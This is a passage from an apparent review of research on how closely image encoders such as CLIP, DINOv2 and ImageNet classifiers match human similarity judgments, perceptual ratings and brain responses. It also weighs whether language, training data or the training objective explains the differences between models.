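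Chang Ortega and colleagues provide related evidence from networks other than CLIP. They kept the architecture and data fixed and varied how much weight the training gave to classifying pictures and to modelling their appearance. Training on both goals, with slightly more weight on appearance, gave the best two-choice score on BAPPS, ahead of training on either goal alone.

TID2013 and KADID-10k contain whole photographs and distorted copies of them, which people rated for quality. A model does well if the copies that people rated worse have embeddings further from the original's. OpenCLIP does better than DINOv1 on both collections, whereas DINOv1 did better on NIGHTS. LPIPS, which is based on AlexNet and was far behind on NIGHTS, does better than both models here, as does FSIM, a formula that uses no neural network. Judging visual appearance therefore involves at least two abilities. DINOv1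 is better than OpenCLIP at judging pose, layout and shape, but older tools beat the frozen embeddings of both models at judging damage to a picture.

*Do Computer Vision Foundation Models Learn the Low-level Characteristics of the Human Visual System?* (Cai, 2025) used even simpler pictures. One experiment paired a uniform field with a small striped patch of varying size. People detect a faint pattern more easily when it covers a larger area. In most of the models, the measured response also grew with area, and DINOv2 roughly matched the human data, but OpenCLIP showed no consistent trend. This is one experiment on artificial stimuli, but it fits the finding that OpenCLIP's embeddings are an unreliable guide to basic visual differences.

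In the 2024 workshop paper *Measuring Human-CLIP Alignment at Different Abstraction Levels*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila Tomás and colleagues compared CLIP and several of its variants on differences ranging from low-level to abstract. They found that the size of the patches into which the network cuts a picture mattered most at every level. The method of computing distances between pictures was also crucial, because some methods reduced agreement with people.

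The NIGHTS results allow a rough check of how much patch size matters. Fu and colleagues tested four pairs of models that differ only in patch size, one pair each for CLIP and OpenCLIP and two for DINOv1. The model with larger patches scored higher in every pair, but only by 0.5 to 1.5 points. With 2,120 test triplets, a score of around 83% is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, so patch size can't explain the 7-point gap between CLIP and DINOv1.

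The workshop paper also found that replacing CLIP's softmax with a sigmoid, as SigLIP does, increased agreement at all levels, especially in the last layers. In the earlier comparison of raw scores on THINGS, however, both SigLIP models did worse than the CLIP models. Those models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sigmoid. Variants of CLIP trained on Chinese captions or medical data agreed with people more, but only on low-level differences, which concern appearance rather than meaning.

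CLIP's agreement with people about distortions can decline during training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of an OpenCLIP ViT-B from its random starting weights up to the 65th pass through its training data. Its accuracy at recognizing objects rose throughout, but its correlation with people's ratings on TID2013 peaked in the first few passes and then gradually fell. The two measures correlated at −0.795 across training.

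The researchers think this happens because the network first learns textures and local patterns, which noise and blur strongly affect, and later comes to rely on shape. They tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and checked which object OpenCLIP recognized. Its preference for texture fell along with its agreement with human judgments on TID2013, and the two curves correlated at 0.852. Noise also reduced its accuracy less as training went on.

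The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak support for it. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, even if neither causes the other, and all the measurements come from a single model. The texture test also compares pictures with captions, so it depends on the text encoder as well as the image encoder. The decline is probably not specific to learning from captions, either. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that better visual features make better measures of perceived similarity only up to a point, after which the two no longer improve together. Part of that work studied ImageNet classifiers, which don't learn from captions.

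## Which properties of objects do people and encoders both use?

People and image encoders both separate animals and food from other things. Image-text encoders match people on animals better than networks trained on ImageNet do, but their unaltered embeddings are among the worst at matching people on vehicles. Scoring models on one property at a time requires a list of the properties people use, which researchers have extracted from people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS.

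### From odd-one-out choices to nameable properties

The method that Zheng and colleagues used to estimate human similarities is called SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding). It gives every object $i$ a vector $x_i$ and turns dot products into choice probabilities with the same softmax that researchers later used to fit $W$. To find the vectors, it minimizes

$$-\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p(\{a_s,b_s\}\mid\{i_s,j_s,k_s\}) + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{d} x_{id}, \qquad x_{id}\ge 0$$

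where $x_{id}$ is object $i$'s value on dimension $d$. Values can't be negative, and the second term puts a cost on every positive one, so a value stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough. This builds in the assumption that most properties don't apply to most objects.

Suppose the three dimensions are "animal", "green" and "household", and SPoSE learns the vectors (2, 0.5, 0) for the lizard, (2, 0, 0.5) for the cat and (0, 1, 0) for the leaf. The dot product of lizard and cat is 4, all of it from the animal dimension. The dot product of lizard and leaf is 0.5, from the green dimension, and that of cat and leaf is 0. The softmax of these gives a 95% probability that people will pair the lizard with the cat.

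Without the two constraints, the individual dimensions would have no particular meaning, because we could rotate all the vectors together without changing any dot product. Each new dimension would then be a mixture of animal, green and household. Most rotations make some values negative or turn zeros into other values, so the constraints rule them out.

The SPoSE model represents the 1,854 THINGS objects with 49 dimensions. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) reports that people could label these dimensions coherently. Some are categories, such as animals and food, and others concern function (tools), material (metal or wood) or appearance (coarse patterns). For any one object, between 6 and 11 dimensions account for most of the predictive accuracy.

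VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) is a later version of the method. SPoSE's penalty amounts to expecting that values thin out steadily as they get larger, but its own results had a spike of values at zero and a broad spread of others. VICE builds this pattern in by starting from the assumption that each value comes from one of two bell curves centred on zero, one narrow and one wide:

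$$p(x_{id}) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

It also estimates how uncertain each value is, and it deletes a dimension if five or fewer objects have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero on that dimension.

SPoSE and VICE predict people's choices on THINGS almost equally well, but VICE uses fewer dimensions, an average of 44 over 20 runs compared with 52 for SPoSE. VICE's dimensions are also more stable, as about 87% had a close match in runs from other random starting points, compared with 81% for SPoSE. Most of the properties therefore come from the human data, although roughly one in eight of VICE's depends on the starting point.

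### Animals, vehicles and sports equipment

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues broke down the odd-one-out scores of frozen networks by 45 VICE dimensions. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so a perfect model could score 100%. They assigned each triplet to the dimension on which the two objects that people paired had the highest combined value. In the example above, lizard and cat have a combined value of 4 for "animal" and 0.5 for each other dimension, so the triplet counts towards the animal score.

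This assignment is approximate. Suppose one object has values of 2.5 for "animal" and 1 for "household", and another has 0 for "animal" and 1 for "household". Their similarity comes entirely from the household dimension, but the triplet counts as an animal one because 2.5 is more than 2. Scores for a single concept therefore include some triplets that people judged using other properties.

Image-text models captured one animal-related dimension well, but networks trained on ImageNet did clearly worst on it with their unaltered embeddings, even though many of ImageNet's classes are animals. This may be because the labels name breeds and species separately, and nothing in the classification loss groups them as animals. The weakness is relative, since Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that food and animal concepts are generally easy to recover from networks.

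Image-text models were among the worst on the vehicle dimension. The best were ResNet classifiers trained with a cosine softmax, a classification loss that scores classes only by the angle between vectors. A model's overall score can therefore hide large differences between concepts, and no type of network is best on all of them before fitting.

After the linear transformation, the models' rankings were much more consistent across concepts. Image-text models and the ViT-G/14 classifier scored highest for almost every concept, and AlexNet and the EfficientNets scored lowest. CLIP and similar models therefore probably did poorly on vehicles before the transformation because of how they weight their features, not because they lack information about vehicles.

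The gap was especially large for a dimension covering sports-related objects, where image-text models and ViT-G/14 did far better than all the other networks. A football, a tennis racket and a pair of skis don't look alike, so an encoder that groups them must have learned something about how people use them or where they appear. ViT-G/14 learned from labels, so captions can't be the only way to learn this.

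Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried to predict each VICE dimension from a network's embedding with regularized linear regression. For the dimensions that matter most to people's choices, the regression explained more than 70% of the variance for most networks. The fit was worse for less important dimensions, and the researchers name sports and royal objects as concepts that are harder to recover. The data could explain part of this decline. If only a few dozen objects have a property, the regression has few examples to learn from, and VICE's estimates of that property are probably noisier.

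### Objects that people hold and use

The THINGS dimensions mostly distinguish broad kinds of object. In *Fine-grained knowledge about manipulable objects*, Walbrin, Sossounov and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on properties that vary among 80 hand-held objects. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people sorted the objects' written names into piles by similarity in how the objects look, how people handle them and what they are for. An algorithm converted the piles into 15 dimensions, five for vision, six for manipulation and four for function. Other people labelled the first dimension of each type roughly as "metal versus other materials", "power versus precision grip" and "cooking versus sports".

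Walbrin and colleagues fed ten greyscale photographs of each object to the image encoder of a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14. They reduced the encoder's output to principal components and used the ten most useful ones in a regression to predict each object's position on a human dimension. In each round, they trained the regression on nine photographs per object and tested it on the tenth. CLIP's features explained between 65% and 80% of the variance on the first dimension of each type, and usually less on later ones.

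The regression in this test was trained on other photographs of every object it was tested on, so it could have succeeded partly by reproducing the score it had learned for, say, a hammer. The researchers' test with 20 new objects is more informative. About ten people per dimension first learned the dimension from examples, then judged which end each new object was closer to. CLIP's predictions explained 71% of the variance in these judgments for metal, 55% for grip and 24% for cooking versus sports. Walbrin and colleagues suggest that the last figure is low because many of the new objects had nothing to do with cooking or sports.

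They also compared CLIP with four ImageNet classifiers, including a ViT-H/14 of the same design. For each pair of models they computed the variance that only CLIP could explain:

$$R^2_{\text{CLIP + classifier}} - R^2_{\text{classifier}}$$

CLIP added substantially more to each classifier than the classifier added to CLIP. CLIP's advantage was generally largest for function, smaller for manipulation and smallest for vision. This agrees with the result for sports equipment, where CLIP also had a large lead on a property that a picture shows only indirectly. But this CLIP model learned from over two billion captioned pictures and the classifiers from the much smaller ImageNet, so the comparison rules out only the network's design as the cause of CLIP's advantage.

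No single component of CLIP's output clearly resembled any of the human dimensions. Predictions improved most as the regression went from one component to five, then more slowly up to 30 or 40. So CLIP doesn't seem to have a single "grip" or "metal" axis, and recovering each property takes a weighted sum of several directions, like those $W$ computes for THINGS.

### Five kinds of animacy

The category "animal" combines several properties. A tree is alive but doesn't move about, and a toy dog looks like an animal but isn't alive. Jozwik, Cichy and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Five animacy dimensions and the CLIP model explain complementary components*, separated five of these properties: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, being able to move and being unpredictable. The five are correlated in most collections of photographs, so the researchers used 128 pictures that a search algorithm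 had selected to make people's ratings of the five properties as independent as possible.

Nineteen people judged how similar the pictures were. The researchers built a table of distances between pictures from the ratings on each of the five animacy properties, and another from CLIP's ResNet-50, then compared each table with the human judgments. CLIP explained about as much of the variance in those judgments as any one of the five properties did. It also explained some variance that none of the five did, and the animacy ratings explained some that CLIP did not.

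As expected, CLIP adds something to the five ratings, because people also compare pictures by shape, colour and kind of object. More interestingly, the ratings also add something to CLIP. Either CLIP lacks some of the information about animacy that people use, or it gives that information too little weight. The study can't show which, because it used plain distances with nothing fitted. Those distances came from the image encoder layer that best matched the human data, not from the final embedding.

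In scalp recordings of the same people's brain activity, CLIP made a unique contribution to predicting the electrical signals between 140 and 196 milliseconds after a picture appeared. "Looking like an animal" made one between 239 and 301 milliseconds. CLIP may therefore capture an earlier stage of visual processing better than a later one, though this is one small experiment with one version of CLIP.

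### Which properties do the networks themselves use?

All these studies start with human properties and look for them in the network, so they can't detect properties that matter to the network but not to people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) therefore derives sparse, non-negative dimensions from both networks and people and compares them. It reports 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the classifier VGG-16. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or does, while VGG-16's mostly concerned visual properties such as colour, shape or texture. CLIP also relied more on visual properties than people did, but its bias was smaller than VGG-16's.

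This helps explain why VGG-16 scores 52% on THINGS before fitting but gains so little from the linear transformation. Visual properties often lead to the same choice that people make from semantic properties, but not for a green lizard and a leaf. Reweighting purely visual dimensions can't fully correct this.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended the approach to 162 networks, including CLIP, DINOv1, SimCLR and many classifiers. They used 12 photographs of each THINGS object, 22,248 in total. For each network they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs and looked for a non-negative matrix $V$ with 50 columns such that

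$$S \approx VV^\top$$

Each column of $V$ is one dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph has that property. To measure how often a dimension reappears in other networks, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with the 50 of another, making the total squared cosine as large as possible. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its matches in the other 161 networks, corrected so that chance level is 0.

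For example, suppose one network has a dimension with values of 2, 2 and 0 for the lizard, the cat and the leaf. A dimension in another network with values of 1, 1 and 0 matches it perfectly, with a squared cosine of 1, because the measure depends only on the proportions between the values. A dimension with values of 2, 0 and 2, which groups the lizard with the leaf, has a squared cosine of 0.25 with the first.

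Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The practical maximum is about 0.84, the level reached by repeated analyses of a single network, so the most widely shared dimensions reached roughly two thirds of it. To interpret the dimensions, the researchers showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. People found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by meaning alone or by both meaning and appearance.

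Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 networks. The same pattern appeared within each network. When Mahner and colleagues split a network's dimensions into halves, the more universal half matched 42% of human choices on average and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Both figures are low, but each half contains only 25 dimensions. Universality had no detectable correlation with the networks' ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or number of parameters (0.08).

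The correlation of 0.76 may partly reflect the choice of networks. Twenty-five of them learned narrow tasks, such as estimating depth, removing noise or finding edges, and nearly all of these had low universality. If they also match human judgments poorly, as seems likely, they would strengthen the correlation without showing much about how CLIP differs from a good classifier. The comparison of halves avoids this problem because it takes place within each network.

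The less universal dimensions influenced a network's similarities about as much as the universal ones did. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the network's table of similarities. The size of this loss was almost unrelated to universality (0.01 over all dimensions). This may explain the gap between raw and fitted scores, because a network's unaltered similarities give full weight to dimensions that mean little to people, and a matrix fitted to human choices can reduce the weight of those dimensions. The explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and the researchers measured similarity with a function of distance, not with cosines. But it is consistent with their finding that retraining nine networks to match human similarity judgments made eight of them more universal.

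The finding that shared dimensions are mostly semantic is consistent with the earlier finding that VGG-16's are mostly visual. VGG-16 can share semantic dimensions with other networks and still have many visual ones, and both kinds affect its similarities. The two studies also extracted the dimensions with different methods, so their counts of visual and semantic dimensions aren't directly comparable.

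### Can people predict what a feature responds to?

If an encoder organizes objects by the properties people use, its individual features should also be easier for people to understand. Colin and colleagues tested this on six vision transformers, including CLIP and SigLIP. They extracted the features by training a sparse autoencoder on each model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each patch of a picture as a combination of a few features from a large set. For most of the models, the set had 7,680 features, and at most 38 could be active in any one patch.

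Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic picture made to activate it as much as possible. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers scored the descriptions by how well they fitted the pictures and how much they agreed across people. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

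The table shows how these three scores correlated with other properties of the six models. Locality is the degree to which a feature responds to a small region of the picture instead of a large one.

| Property of the model | Pointing | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with people, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
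| Agreement with people, coarse-grained Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agreement with people, fine-grained Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Agreement with people, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation (labeling each region of a picture) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches that belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Only the correlations in the first two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that neither fine-grained agreement nor benchmark performance affects how easily people understand a model's features.

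With six models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to count as significant, so the other correlations could be real too. Models that were better at segmentation tended to have features that were harder to describe, and this correlation (−0.77) is stronger than any of those for coarse-grained Levels triplets. The data fit the conclusion that better benchmark results don't make features easier to understand, but they can't show that the two are unrelated. The effect of coarse-grained agreement also can't be separated from that of locality, because both rise with the interpretability scores.

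The result for THINGS also depends on the choice of classifiers. People located the supervised ViT-B's features best. With a correlation of 0.84 across six models, no model's two rankings can differ by more than two places, so this ViT-B must be among the top three in agreement with people on THINGS. Yet the ViT-B classifier in the earlier comparison of raw scores was barely above chance, far below DINOv2 and SigLIP. Either the two classifiers were trained differently, or the two studies measured agreement differently. If Colin and colleagues had tested a ViT-B like the earlier one, the correlation might have been much weaker.

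A shorter report by three of the same researchers, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), also finds that coarse-grained agreement correlates more strongly with how easy a model's features are to understand. Fine-grained agreement was uniformly high across the models, which may be why it predicted nothing. If models hardly differ in fine-grained agreement, comparing them can't show whether it makes their features easier to understand.

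## Is the difference due to language, training data or the objective?

Captions help a network match people's judgments, but they aren't necessary. Among networks trained on the same 15 million images, those also trained on captions predict people's choices better. But DINOv2 and the ViT-G/14 classifier, which were trained without captions, nearly match CLIP on THINGS after a linear transformation.

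The usual comparison, between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier, can't isolate the cause of CLIP's advantage because the two models differ in three ways. CLIP learned from about 300 times as many pictures. Its pictures came with free text, which can mention several objects and what they are for, instead of a single label. And its loss compares pictures with captions instead of a fixed list of classes. If CLIP places a lizard nearer to a cat than the classifier does, captions such as "my new pet" could be the reason. But seeing many pictures of both animals indoors, on sofas or in people's hands, could have the same effect even without captions.

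### Different losses on the same pictures

The loss is the easiest of the three to isolate. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet with the same settings except for the loss or its regularization. They also tested ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet images without labels, but these came from several research groups, so their other settings vary.

| Loss | Labels | ImageNet accuracy | THINGS, raw | THINGS, fitted |
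|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | yes | 77.86% | 52.82% | 56.73% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | yes | 76.94% | 50.89% | 55.97% |
| Cross-entropy with logit penalty | yes | 77.67% | 47.67% | 54.21% |
| Squared error | yes | 77.13% | – | 49.87% |
| SimCLR | no | 69.68% | 47.28% | 56.37% |
| MoCo-v2 | no | 66.40% | 47.85% | 55.94% |
| SwAV | no | 74.92% | 42.27% | 51.79% |
| Barlow Twins | no | 71.80% | 42.44% | 50.50% |
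| RotNet | no | 54.93% | 39.83% | 50.82% |

The logit penalty discourages large class scores, and RotNet learns to predict how far a picture is rotated. MoCo-v2 is contrastive, like SimCLR. SwAV and Barlow Twins also compare altered copies of a photograph, but without pushing the copies away from other photographs.

The loss matters both before and after fitting. The four classifiers' fitted scores differ by almost seven points, although their ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same. Among the self-supervised networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 score four to six points higher than SwAV and Barlow Twins both before and after fitting, although they are worse at recognizing objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that contrasting each picture with others helps. CLIP's loss also includes such contrasts, which may partly explain its advantage.

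SimCLR's fitted score matches those of the better classifiers, so ImageNet's labels seem to add little to what a linear transformation can extract. But the best classifier, the cosine softmax network, still scores three points lower than CLIP's ResNet-50.

Architecture and size still matter little after fitting. Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the same loss all have fitted scores between 54.97% and 56.05%. They range from small networks designed for phones to much larger ones, with ImageNet accuracies from 72% to 81%.

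That leaves the data, the captions and CLIP's loss. The captions and the loss are hard to separate, because the loss compares images with text and can't be computed without it.

### More pictures without captions

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared Vision Transformers trained on the usual 1.28 million ImageNet images with others of the same design trained on the full 14 million. The larger collection raised the fitted score of a small network by eight points and that of a ViT-B by six. But a ViT-L did not improve (51.42% with the smaller set, 51.27% with the full one), and none of the three scored above 57%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more images, because the full collection also has 22,000 categories instead of 1,000.

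Choosing the data with human vision in mind didn't help either. EcoSet, another collection of labeled photographs, was partly meant to produce networks closer to human perception than those trained on ImageNet. But AlexNet reached a fitted score of 53.84% when trained on ImageNet and 51.30% when trained on EcoSet.

The caption-free models that rival CLIP trained on far more pictures than those that don't, three billion for ViT-G/14 and 142 million for DINOv2. But their scores don't show that pictures alone are enough. ViT-G/14 learned from category names, which are a very brief form of language. DINOv2's loss uses no labels, but Meta built the training set by selecting web pictures that resembled those in curated collections, including ImageNet, so human categories influenced which pictures DINOv2 learned from.

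Training on a huge number of pictures doesn't always make a model's embeddings human-like. Meta trained SEER on about a billion unlabeled Instagram pictures, yet in the blind-matching test by Takahashi and colleagues it did far worse than a CLIP model trained on just 12 million captioned pictures. This suggests that captions help, but SEER and CLIP also differ in their training objective and in the kind of pictures they were trained on. Takahashi and colleagues didn't test DINOv2, which might have done much better than SEER.

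### Adding captions to the same pictures

A cleaner test would compare networks trained on the same pictures with and without the captions. Mu and colleagues trained such networks, in several sizes, on YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million captioned photographs. One version uses SimCLR's loss and ignores the captions, another uses CLIP's loss, and their own method, SLIP, uses both losses.

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) compared these networks with people learning a hidden rule. In the first experiment, 91 people saw 120 THINGS photographs, one at a time, and decided which of two dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. They found out after every choice whether they were right. The right answer depended on how metallic the object was for some participants, how closely it was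 related to food for others, and how closely it was related to animals for the rest. These properties are dimensions from the SPoSE model of human similarity judgments. Objects above the median on the relevant dimension belonged to one dinosaur, and those below it to the other.

In the second experiment, 82 other people each made 60 choices between two photographs. After each choice, they saw how many points each photograph was worth. The points ranged from 0 to 100 and rose with one of the same three properties. No photograph appeared twice in either experiment, so participants had to generalize from earlier objects to new ones.

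The researchers gave each network's embeddings the same task. Before every trial, they fitted a simple linear model to the photographs and answers the participant had seen so far, and used it to estimate the category or reward of the next photograph. They then tested how well these estimates predicted what the participant chose, including the mistakes. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}}$$

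where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the participant's choices. A model that gives each option a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693 per choice, so it scores 0. One that gives 80% to every option the person actually picks has a loss of 0.223 and scores 0.68.

CLIP models took the top seven places out of 86 in the category task and the top six in the reward task. In the category task, sixteen sets of embeddings predicted people's choices better than the SPoSE dimensions that defined the rules. Fourteen were from CLIP models, one was from a large ImageNet classifier and one was from a version of DINOv2 adjusted to human judgments.

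Vision models trained on more pictures tended to predict people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.52, and CLIP models had the largest training sets. But training set size doesn't fully explain CLIP's advantage. Among networks trained on the same dataset, YFCC15M, CLIP predicted choices better than SimCLR at every network size. SLIP, which adds comparisons between pictures to CLIP's training, predicted them best at every size, which suggests that these comparisons teach a network something that captions don't.

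Another measurement on the same networks gave the opposite ranking. Demircan and colleagues compared each network's embeddings with the human-derived features behind the tasks, using a measure called linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ are a network's embeddings and the rows of $T$ are the human-derived vectors for the same photographs, both centered, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert T^\top T\rVert_F}, \qquad \lVert X^\top T\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(t_i\cdot t_j)$$

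In the second equation, the numerator multiplies the network's similarity for each pair of photographs by the human-derived similarity for that pair, then sums the products. CKA is therefore the cosine between two similarity tables, which makes it close to representational similarity analysis on unaltered embeddings. SimCLR scored higher than CLIP on CKA.

When both were trained on the same 15 million pictures, SimCLR's unaltered similarities were closer than CLIP's to the human-derived ones, but CLIP's features were more useful once a linear model could reweight them. The researchers found this surprising, though it resembles the difference between raw and fitted scores on THINGS. CKA uses the network's features with their existing weights, whereas the learning tasks fit new weights with a linear model. Captions may therefore improve the features in an embedding without improving its raw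 similarities.

The tasks also have more in common with THINGS than with tests of appearance such as NIGHTS. A model's score on the tasks correlated with its accuracy on THINGS (0.54 for raw accuracy, 0.61 for fitted) but not with its score on NIGHTS. All three rules concern what an object is or what it is made of, and a rule about pose or colour might have favoured SimCLR.

Even with the same pictures, the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a caption can contain information that a second, altered copy of the photograph can't. Demircan and colleagues raise this as a possible unfair advantage for CLIP, but it is also how language would be expected to help. The experiment shows that captions help, but not whether they help because they are in human language or just because they provide more information about each picture.

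### Category labels or whole sentences?

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of human annotation, captions and category labels, using two networks with the same design, training pictures and random starting weights. One network learned to predict the categories in a scene, and the other learned to predict MPNet's embedding of the scene's caption. MPNet is a language model that turns sentences into vectors. This comparison isolates the effect of the text better than comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier does, although the caption network's loss differs from CLIP's.

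To get the human data, the researchers asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs of everyday scenes on a screen by similarity. The same people arranged 100 captions, one for each photograph, in a separate session. Each caption appeared as an asterisk until the participant selected it.

From the fourth layer onwards, the network trained on caption embeddings matched people's arrangements significantly better than the one trained on categories, and this held across ten pairs of networks with different starting weights. This network also matched people's arrangements of photographs better than MPNet's own caption embeddings did, so it must have kept useful information from the pictures that the caption embeddings left out.

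The advantage over category labels has at least two possible reasons. A sentence such as "a man throws a frisbee to his dog" describes an action, which the labels "person", "dog" and "frisbee" leave out. MPNet has also learned from a large amount of text that dogs are more like cats than like frisbees, and the network learns this from the positions of MPNet's vectors. Training a third network to predict MPNet embeddings of the category names alone would help to distinguish these two explanations.

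Captions can convey much of the similarity people see between photographs. Averaged over participants, the similarities from arranging photographs and from arranging captions correlated at 0.781, so they share about 61% of their variance. The agreement was also significant in the first session, before anyone had seen the other kind of item. The average correlation between one person's arrangement of photographs and another's arrangement of captions was only 0.161, so the strong agreement appears only after averaging removes noise and personal differences.

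Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, went further by testing embeddings made only from text descriptions of pictures. Five image-captioning models described each of 100 photographs of scenes, and language models trained only on text turned the descriptions into embeddings. The researchers compared these embeddings with how eight other people had arranged the photographs. Some of the embeddings matched the arrangements better than any of the image features the researchers tried, including those from CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT. The best came close to the noise ceiling.

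A good description can preserve most of what people use to compare scenes, so captions are a plausible source of human-like structure. However, the reported results use the best-matching layer for each participant, which slightly favors networks with more layers. The test also used scenes with people, animals and places. A sentence may add less to photographs of single objects, such as those in THINGS.

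Caption quality also mattered. Captions written by online workers for the COCO collection were shorter and less fluent than the machine-written ones, and their embeddings matched people's arrangements less well. The captions in CLIP's training data come from ordinary web pages and are probably worse than either. Training on better captions might improve an image encoder, but this experiment didn't test that because it only embedded captions.

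### Predicting brain responses

Researchers have also used brain recordings to study this question. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in small regions of the brain called voxels. The two common methods are encoding and representational similarity analysis. Encoding fits a regression that predicts each voxel's response from a network's features, so it can reweight those features, much as a linear transformation fitted to human judgments does. Representational similarity analysis usually involves no fitting.

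The evidence is mixed on whether language explains the difference. Simkova and colleagues cite studies by Conwell and colleagues and by Aria Wang and colleagues as showing that networks that align pictures with language predict visual responses better. Bavaresco and colleagues cite earlier work that found the training data matter more than the objective. These findings could both be true, since the most successful image-text models also had very large training sets.

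Bavaresco and colleagues analyzed eight people's brain responses to 906 photographs, in areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. The participants saw no captions in the scanner, but the best caption embeddings predicted their responses almost as well as image features did. With representational similarity analysis, the two did about equally well, and each accounted for less than half of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

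Text can predict a brain response that depends on appearance, because photographs that look alike tend to have similar descriptions. Captions of beach scenes nearly all mention sand or sea, for example, and the pictures share colours and a horizon. These brain areas may therefore not encode anything like language, even though text predicts their responses.

Matching brain responses is also different from matching similarity judgments. Bavaresco and colleagues note that judgments reflect meanings that high-level visual areas don't represent, probably because people think about the pictures before arranging them. The brain areas also differ from each other. Within a language model, the layers that best matched face and body areas matched place areas poorly, and vice versa.

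More training data also affects agreement with behaviour and agreement with the brain differently. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, reports Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that agreement with human behaviour keeps improving as the training set grows, while agreement with the brain levels off. He adds that networks explain only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in high-level visual cortex, and that this figure has hardly changed in ten years. Such benchmarks usually measure behaviour by patterns of recognition errors, not similarity judgments. Still, a training method could strongly affect how well a network matches human similarity judgments without affecting how well it predicts brain activity.

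### What monkeys learn without language

Monkeys see much as people do but have no human language or culture, so they offer a rough test of what vision can do without them. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang, Okazawa and colleagues trained three monkeys to sort photographs into two groups. The monkeys got feedback on training pictures and then had to sort new ones. They completed more than ten such tasks over roughly 315,000 trials.

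The monkeys learned common rules, such as animate versus inanimate, within two or three days and applied them to kinds of object they had not seen in training. They could also tell indoor from outdoor scenes and physically large objects from small ones. When the researchers assigned pictures or objects to the two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalized poorly. But they also failed to generalize a rule separating Eastern from Western cultural objects, which people generalized well.

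Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved more like networks trained to align images with language.

The failure on cultural objects supports the idea that language, or the knowledge that comes with it, gives people categories that vision doesn't. A teapot and a paper fan look very different, but captions may connect both with Japan. The monkeys' successes support the opposing view, because animacy and size are among the broadest distinctions people make between objects, and the monkeys could learn them without words. They did need feedback based on the human categories, just as a frozen encoder needs a matrix fitted to human judgments, but the features must already have been there for the feedback to work.

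People differ from laboratory monkeys in visual experience as well as language. Most people have seen far more teapots, temples and cowboy hats, often together with other things from the same culture. Wang leaves open whether monkeys with richer experience would learn the cultural rules. The comparison between image-only and image-text networks has a similar weakness unless both learned from the same pictures.

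### Does language supply the structure, or do enough pictures?

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information, which for them includes category labels as well as captions, is critical for matching people's representations of individual objects. The experiments on matched pictures by Demircan and colleagues and by Simkova and colleagues also suggest that language matters. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks of human visual similarity* compared five networks on line drawings and found that the one trained on pictures and descriptions best explained which drawings people found similar. This is weaker support because the five networks did not share a training set.

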